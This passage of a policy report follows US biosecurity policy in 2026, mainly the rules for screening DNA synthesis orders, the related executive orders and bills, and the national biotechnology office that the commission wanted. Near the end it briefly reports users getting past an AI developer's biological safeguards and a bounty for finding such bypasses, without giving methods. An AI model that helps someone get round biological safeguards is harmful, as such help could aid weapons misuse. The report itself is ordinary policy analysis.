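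On August 27, 2026, Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell proposed a smaller substitute, a bill to put one senior Commerce Department official in charge of biomanufacturing competitiveness. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology endorsed the bill. The official could study supply chains and advocate for industry within that department, but would have no authority to settle a dispute between the FDA and the EPA.

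### The administration's science plans

The White House wrote a good deal about biotechnology in 2026 but did not create the job the commission wanted. In July it told agencies to prioritize basic research in the biological sciences and proposed new kinds of research organizations and faster grants, according to the trade group MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 07.23.26* (2026). In August it released a *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* that gave biotechnology a prominent place, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 08.20.26* (2026).

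The strategy evidently didn't satisfy Young. In a September 24 interview with Maddox (2026), *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*, he was still calling for a biotechnology leader who "has the president's ear". By then the White House was also trying to replace lost expertise on biological threats. It had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of Biden's term, but staff cuts early in Trump's second term depleted the team, according to the *Philadelphia Inquirer* story *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore that capacity. But a rebuilt biosecurity team would deal with attacks and outbreaks, and Young also wanted someone to lead on the industry.

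On October 8 the administration launched what it called *the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), at a summit named after its report *Science: A New Golden Age*. The NSF had set out its part in September. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) described simpler funding programmes, more use of AI and more support for early-career researchers. These changes could help biotechnology laboratories, but they don't give anyone authority over biotechnology across the government. On October 9 Young issued a statement on the initiatives, in which the commission stressed the value of American scientific leadership.

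The National Biotechnology Initiative Act had therefore still not become law in the autumn of 2026. Both Armed Services committees had put biotechnology provisions into their defense bills for fiscal 2027, which gave the act's sponsors one more chance to add the office to that legislation before the end of the year. The commission's authority runs out on December 31, and the bill expires a few days later with the current Congress. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it without the commission's staff to promote it.

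## What happened to the rules on AI, biosecurity and DNA synthesis screening?

Biden made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal research money in 2024. Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, asked for a replacement in May, and issued it in November 2026, 15 months late. The new policy is much stricter than Biden's, but it still applies only to people and institutions that take federal money. The commission supported screening, but the two White Houses issued the rules.

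### Why AI policy meets biotechnology policy at the DNA supplier

An AI model can propose a genetic sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule. Someone then has to test whether it does anything, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out, and many designs may not work. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which can check both the sequence and the customer before making it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the main chokepoint for catching misuse, even as AI spreads into other steps of weapons development.

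In nucleic acid synthesis screening, software compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match is called a "sequence of concern". Vaccine researchers also order such sequences, so a match doesn't prove bad intent, and the supplier has to find out who the customer is and why they want it. This follow-up by staff is expensive. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* how two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check in 2009. Critics thought it would miss too much, and the companies dropped it within months.

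Proposals to require screening predate the current worry about AI. In 2002 scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. Officials preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easy to update and needed no regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services published the first set in 2010. The government did not adopt the board's funding condition until 2024.

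AI also makes the screening itself harder. According to NIST, AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools don't recognize.

### Biden's rules

In October 2023 the health department replaced its 2010 guidance with a broader but still voluntary version. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, the new guidance asks suppliers to verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and everyone involved to record transfers. It also asks makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA or RNA in a user's own laboratory, to check their customers and ensure that the machines identify sequences of concern before making them.

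Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.4, which covers AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gave OSTP 180 days to write a framework for screening DNA synthesis orders. It told agencies that fund life sciences research to make compliance with the framework a condition of funding. NIST had to work with industry on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security had to develop a way of testing whether DNA suppliers met them. The order also commissioned studies of how AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

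The order also required companies to report to the government on AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The reporting rule did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

OSTP published its framework on April 29, 2024, almost exactly on time. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025). They showed compliance by issuing a statement, either on a public website or to the customer and the funding agency. This was a weakness, because suppliers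 had an interest in selling DNA and were vouching for their own checks.

The framework was supposed to take effect in two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would screen orders of 200 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) against lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. From October 13, 2026, they would screen orders as short as 50 nucleotides and look for a wider range of harmful sequences.

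Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. He didn't withdraw the DNA synthesis screening framework that the order had created, but as Mehta and Hopkins note, the revocation put the framework's standing in doubt. Its April start date still arrived, and nine days later Trump told OSTP to revise or replace it. Epstein and colleagues treat that instruction as cancelling the funding requirement. The official notice in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. For the next year and a half, universities buying DNA had good reason to be unsure which rules applied.

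### What the commission asked for

The commission published an issue paper, *Gene Synthesis Security*, in April 2024, the same month as Biden's framework. In the biosecurity section of its April 2025 report (section 4.4), it recommends that Congress direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology research and innovation (recommendation 4.4a). The agencies would still have to settle most of the technical detail.

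The commissioners proposed spending far more on making AI models useful, through the Web of Biological Data and the data standards, than on restraining them. Members of Congress have since introduced S. 4069, a bill that would have NIST write such data standards.

In August 2025 Axios reported that Young, the commission's chair, had further proposals on safety, including a body at the Commerce Department to carry out safety evaluations. The department already had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST unit that tests AI models, so the proposal was partly meant to give such work a firmer basis in law.

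### Trump's instructions in 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, four weeks after the commission's report came out. The order mainly targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that could make a disease agent more harmful or more contagious. It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the DNA synthesis screening framework and called for effective enforcement.

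The order also required a strategy for screening purchases made without federal money. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, considered this more significant than the enforcement terms. Privately funded work makes up an estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

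The White House included similar ideas in its AI Action Plan that July. Institutions that receive federal research funding would have to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary attestation. OSTP would convene agencies and companies to find a way for suppliers to share information about potentially malicious customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test advanced AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. These were recommendations to agencies, so they did not bind suppliers.

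The 90-day deadline passed at the start of August with no new framework. The month before, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening. By then the rules had already changed direction twice in seven months. ARI wanted Congress to write the screening requirement into law.

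### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

Executive Order 14292 also required OSTP to replace Biden's 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research within 120 days. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026, about ten months late. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research, including international research without appropriate oversight, are "too risky to pursue", as reported in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). He also said that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for reporting risks.

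The policy applies when researchers use a computer to design an agent that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function and then plan to make it. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

This makes sense if most designs fail or are harmless, and it spares much ordinary research. It also relies heavily on the later checks, because a finished model can spread to people with no connection to the laboratory that built it.

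No federal law gives an agency broad power to regulate AI models, so their developers still set most of the safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for managing biological and other serious risks. The company also offers up to $50,000 to people who find a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Anthropic proposed in June that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. In September, it reported that some users had circumvented its own biological safeguards. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic didn't assert that they intended harm.

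### The November 2026 screening policy

The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, also known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026, three weeks after the second stage of Biden's rules had been due to start. The table compares the two sets of rules. Its entries for the new policy draw on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, and on CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

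| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, through their choice of supplier | The same group, explicitly including subrecipients of grants |
| Order length | 200 nucleotides or more, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
| Verification | Suppliers attest to their own compliance | NIST tests screeners, and the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers |
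| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on the sale of machines | Machines must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited offline use |
| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Penalties | Compliance is a condition of funding | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and possible fraud liability |
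| Start | April 26, 2025 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |

The biggest change is in verification. A supplier can qualify for the list only if it sends its orders through a NIST-verified "screener", the service or system that checks the sequences. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run adversarial tests on screeners and suppliers to see what they miss. Under Biden's framework, a buyer mostly had to trust the supplier's statement.

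The rule on benchtop synthesizers also closes a gap. A supplier can refuse to ship an order, but no supplier sees what a laboratory makes on its own synthesizer. The new policy requires screening each time someone uses the machine.

The policy links compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, so a university that breaks the rules while taking federal money could face severe penalties beyond losing a grant. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Administrators will therefore probably want to control DNA purchases centrally, even though the requirements won't all apply until late 2027.

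The policy puts these duties on suppliers and their customers, but the Congressional Research Service observes that it doesn't necessarily put any on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. In this policy and the July one, the White House chose to regulate the making of biological material and left the software mostly unregulated.

### Who remains outside the policy

Companies, private laboratories and individuals that don't take federal life sciences money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. The White House says agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found nothing in it to enforce this. Some suppliers will screen everyone because running two systems is awkward. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that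 do.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further limits that American specialists described in interviews with *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague, and expected a heavy new workload for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the rules on synthesizers apply to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require it, so many will stay in use without the new controls. Gronvall also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, because screening can't prevent every outbreak.

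The policy has no direct force abroad, but foreign suppliers may screen orders anyway. American buyers purchase roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins, so foreign suppliers have a strong commercial reason to meet American requirements. The largest Chinese suppliers already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen. The European Union is considering its own law, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue.

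Funding is a more immediate problem. The policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford, the third specialist, said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and isn't certain to get the money. A delay would hold up the rest of the policy, because suppliers can't qualify until NIST has verified some screeners.

The policy is also as easy to revise as Biden's framework was. It calls for a review at least every four years, but a new president could change it without waiting for one.

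### The screening bills

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. The Commerce Department would write binding rules and update them at least every two years, and NIST would develop the supporting standards and tools. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the attorney general could sue violators. Suppliers could get technical help with ambiguous orders, and the customer information they submit would be exempt from public records requests.

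A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) still lists it there. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one that covers every supplier, reseller and synthesizer manufacturer, whoever the customer is. It also wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter. The manufacturers have a commercial motive as well as a public one,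 since a universal rule would stop rivals from saving money by skipping the checks. A law on DNA orders would give the AI companies an added safeguard that someone else has to run. Large DNA suppliers could also absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could entrench the large suppliers.

Neither Cotton nor Klobuchar sits on the commission, and the commission's general support for screening is not an endorsement of their bill or the House one. Mehta and Hopkins list the commission's 2024 paper and 2025 report among 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But their count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, as well as Executive Order 14081, which did not require screening. Much of this activity came from Congress, which has not yet required private buyers or their suppliers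 to do anything. Both current bills will expire with this Congress unless they pass, and NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next one.
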